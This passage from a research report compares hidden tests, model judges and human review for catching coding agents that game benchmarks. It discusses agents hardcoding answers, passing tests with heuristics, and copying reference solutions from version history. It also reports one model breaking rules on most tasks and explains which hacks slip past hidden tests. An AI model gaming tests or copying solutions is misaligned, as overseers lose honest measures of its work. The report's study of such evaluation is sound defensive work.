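If agents fail on combinations of features because no visible test contains one, adding such tests should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this, first adding visible tests that combine features and then adding combinations about as difficult as those in the hidden tests. They did not change the hidden tests.

On the SQL task, the first addition cut the gap from 35 points to 9, a difference of about three hidden tests. On the C compiler task, richer tests raised the gap by 25 points, and on several other tasks the gap barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when an agent can build the combined feature but has had no signal that it should. They may not help when the feature is too hard, and in a compiler, fixing one part can easily break another.

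The gap between the visible and hidden scores doesn't measure this well on its own, because it also shrinks if harder visible tests lower the visible score. A firm that adds visible tests should check whether the hidden score rises.

Code can pass one large test suite in full and still fail held-out tests from another. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, which has 186,000 lines, under continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it against GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 C programs, and it handles all of them correctly. They didn't use SpecBench, but Zhao and colleagues later ran the compiler on SpecBench's tests, where it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. That gap of 14.5 points is small compared with the median of 55 points for agents working alone on the same task.

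Most of the compiler's failures came from accepting programs that are not valid C. For example, it compiled a call that passes three arguments to a function that takes two, and a program that declares the same variable twice. The torture suite checks that valid programs give the right output, so a compiler can pass all of it without rejecting anything.

The 83.3% also overstates how well the compiler did on held-out tests. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 come from the torture suite, so they weren't held out from this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed about 99 of the other 149, or 66%. It also passed more than 97% of the tests that combine features in valid programs, which leaves at least 48 failures among the 61 tests with invalid programs. For a firm that needs a compiler to catch programmers' mistakes, that count is much more useful than the overall score.

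### Does a gap show that the agent cheated?

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. They treat any positive gap as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests. Their own inspection of the programs doesn't support such a broad reading. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, features that work only in isolation, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits, and deliberate exploits were rare. They also say the SQL failure was not deliberate.

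An agent that works honestly can still score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones because the hidden tests are harder. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 90% of the time, and its failures are independent. It passes 90% of tests that use one feature but only 0.9^3, or about 73%, of tests that use three. That is a 17-point gap without any attempt to game the tests. The gap grows if the agent spends its time fixing whatever the visible tests expose, as most customers would want.

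A gap between visible and held-out test scores can have causes other than gaming the visible tests. Claude's C Compiler has such a gap on SpecBench, even though its developers didn't work towards the benchmark's visible tests.

Weaker models also had larger gaps in SpecBench. This fits the view that most of the gap is unfinished engineering, since a weaker model would have more trouble making features work together. In the experiments with a simulated user, however, the models with better private scores took deliberate shortcuts more often, by exploiting the public answers. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

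A gap of zero doesn't prove that the work is good either. Some agents' compilers had no gap because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests.

A result in an earlier version of the SpecBench study is similarly hard to interpret. Agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that graphics processors run when training a model. The public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of a whole training workload. Zhao and colleagues counted an optimization as reward hacking if the kernel became faster but training didn't, which happened in 73.8% of cases. But if a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast reduces total training time by only 1%. Ordinary variation in timing could easily hide that saving, so a real improvement would be counted as a hack.

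The size of a gap is more informative than its existence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, including runs that a model judge labelled honest. The runs it labelled as hacking had much larger median gaps. The judge had seen the held-out scores, so its labels don't independently confirm that large gaps indicate hacking. Still, it seems sensible to treat a small gap as normal and a large one as a reason to read the code and the log.

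A reviewer needs that log to establish cheating. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) require direct evidence that the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation or misrepresented its work, that it did so knowingly, and that the act affected the grade or was meant to. If the log doesn't show all three, they don't call the pass a violation, though it can still be "unearned", for instance because the tests accepted incomplete work.

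Even with full logs, people disagree about how to classify passing runs. Two of the authors separately sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate, unearned and violation, and gave the same label to 31. The model judges matched the authors on all 31, but those were presumably the easier cases.

Luo and colleagues also found a kind of cheating that a hidden test can't detect. Across the benchmarks studied, a common method was to find the reference solution in the project's version history and copy it. The copy passes the hidden tests because it is correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 broke the rules in at least one run on 36 of the 49 tasks compared. The rate was much lower for newer models, at 4 of 36 tasks for Claude Fable 5.1 and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra, though the test settings weren't the same for every model. Copying makes a benchmark score useless as a measure of ability,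 but a firm may care less if the code works and it has the right to use it.

### Narrow solutions that pass the hidden tests

Gabor and colleagues compared hidden tests with model judges on EvilGenie, their benchmark of 154 hard programming-contest problems. They gave the problems to Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents could read and edit the file that held the visible tests and their answers, and didn't know that other tests existed.

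Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were hacks. Three used what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic, a method that works on many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. The hidden tests correctly rejected all four, but these cases show that failing a hidden test doesn't prove an agent cheated.

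On the 145 problems whose tests were consistent with the problem statement, no solution with hardcoded answers passed all the hidden tests. The other nine problems were ambiguous. In some, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, and in others a test was wrong. On these nine problems, each of the three agents produced one hack that passed all the hidden tests.

Hidden tests were much worse at catching heuristics. A typical heuristic might calculate the answer properly for small inputs and return 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. On the unambiguous problems, six of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed the visible tests, and the hidden tests caught only three of them.

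These misses follow from EvilGenie's random split, which hides up to 30% of each problem's existing cases. Suppose a heuristic gives the wrong answer on r of the original cases. It passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one only if all r of those cases land in the hidden part. The chance of that is roughly

0.3^r

The chance that a fault fails a held-out test but no visible one is 30% if one case in the suite exposes it, 9% if two do and under 3% if three do. When more cases expose it, a visible test will usually fail, and the agent can see the problem. If no case exposes the fault, the chance is zero however the suite is split.

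A model judge flagged the three heuristics that passed every test, which is how Gabor and colleagues found them. The judge read the problem statement and the finished code, looking for signs of hacking such as stored answers and reads of the test file. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as judge flagged every known hack and wrongly flagged one solution, which had an adjustable setting. Hidden tests added little to what the judge found.

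That is encouraging for judges, but the evidence is thin. The set used to compare judges had only 12 examples of reward hacking, and a judge that misses a fifth of all hacks would still catch all 12 about 7% of the time. People reviewed the flagged solutions but only spot-checked the rest, so they could have overlooked a hack that passed the tests and fooled the judges. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges much less reliable on changes to real projects.

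The agents in this comparison date from 2025. The May 2026 revision of the paper adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but Gabor and colleagues checked those with a judge, not hidden tests.

### Requirements that the functional tests leave out

A program can pass all its tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied requirements that come up when maintainers review a proposed change. In one task, for example, the agent must raise an error when a table contains an unsupported data type. The extra requirement, or constraint, is that the error message must name the type. A patch whose message omits the type fixes the reported problem but breaks the constraint.

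He and colleagues took constraints from real review comments and had a language model build 303 new repair tasks around them in 75 Python projects. Each task has separate tests for the repair and for the constraint, along with two sample patches, one that passes only the repair tests and one that passes both sets. The patches show that meeting the constraint takes more than making the repair, and that a program can do both.

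The agents received the constraint in writing but not the tests.

| Model | Passed the repair tests | Also met the constraint | Share that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 53.6% |
| All four | 644 | 423 | 34.3% |

A suite that tested only the repair would have passed 221 patches that broke a requirement the agent had been given. When He and colleagues left the requirement out of the instructions, about 49% of the patches that passed the repair tests broke it. Agents broke it less often when it was written down, but including it also seems to have made the repair harder. The four models together passed the repair tests about 706 times when the instructions omitted the requirement and 644 times when they included it.

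The three stronger models often broke constraints that required a fix to cover more than the reported case. GPT-5.5 met 63% of these after a successful repair, and GPT-5.4-mini met 46%.

He and colleagues chose tasks in which a natural repair could break the constraint, and they ran each model only once per task, so the 34% doesn't estimate how often ordinary patches have such problems. Hidden tests detected the 221 violations, so the figure doesn't show a limit of hidden tests in general either. To catch such violations, a suite has to include a test for each constraint. He and colleagues had already removed review comments about naming, formatting and documentation, which they couldn't test in this way.

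In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent never saw the original developers' tests. It passed them in 38% of runs, with a wide margin of error.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, and none was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed all the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults such as brittle code. In one of the four, the main function was wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from the start. The repair times are rough guesses about four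 patches, made by people who hadn't written the original code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger and better study. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 had passed its hidden tests. METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included new tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

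The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge scores were on average 24 points below their test scores, and METR concludes that about half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down a good patch from a model as one from a person. That seems reasonable, but METR had no way to check it.

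Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. Better hidden tests could have caught some of these failures.

The agents in this study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets the reviewer's comments and revises the patch, so some rejected patches might have been accepted after revision. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and recent models may well do better. In METR's figures, code quality had already improved between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

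### Comparing hidden tests, model judges and code review

A hidden test runs the program, a model judge usually reads the code or the log, and a human reviewer reads the code with some knowledge of the project. The table gives our assessment of how well each of these three methods works on the problems described in this report.

| Problem | Hidden tests | Model judge | Human code review |
|---|---|---|---|
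| Stored answers for visible tests | Very good, since almost any new input fails | Good on short programs | Probably good, if someone opens the right file |
| Method that works only on common inputs | Only as good as the inputs | Good on contest problems, unproven elsewhere | Depends on how well the reviewer knows the problem |
| Features that fail in combination | Good if a test combines them | Little direct evidence | Hard without running the program |
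| Copied reference solution | None, because the copy is correct | Good if the judge sees the log | Poor without the log |
| Something other than the requested product | None if the tests never use that product | Little direct evidence | Good if the reviewer checks what arrived |
| Code that is hard to maintain | Almost none | Little direct evidence | Good, but reviewers disagree |

The fifth row refers to cases like the one Ma and colleagues found, where a demo passed every test but the library the customer requested was incomplete.

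Model judges look much better in EvilGenie than in the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, where models that reviewed finished implementations did little better than chance. This is probably because the judges answered different questions. A table of stored answers is easy to recognize in code, even for a reader who couldn't solve the problem. But a judge deciding whether a program meets a request has to work out what the program should do in every case, and it can make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the program. So a judge is more useful for finding special cases in code and suspicious steps in a log than for deciding whether the work is right.

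Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. In METR's study, they rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted. Some of those rejections may reflect changed standards, and the reviewers rated most of the rejected patches as close to acceptable. Maintainers mostly agreed with the hidden tests when a patch failed. They reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. However, those tests came from SWE-bench Verified, which had already been screened by hand. Other suites can be much worse, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro.

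Code review also costs the most per patch, so it makes sense to turn reviewers' comments into tests where possible. If a reviewer rejects a patch because an error message doesn't name the unsupported type, the firm can add that rule to the specification and a test for it to the hidden suite. The next agent can then read the rule before it starts, and the reviewer can spend the time on things tests can't check, such as whether people will still understand the code in a year.
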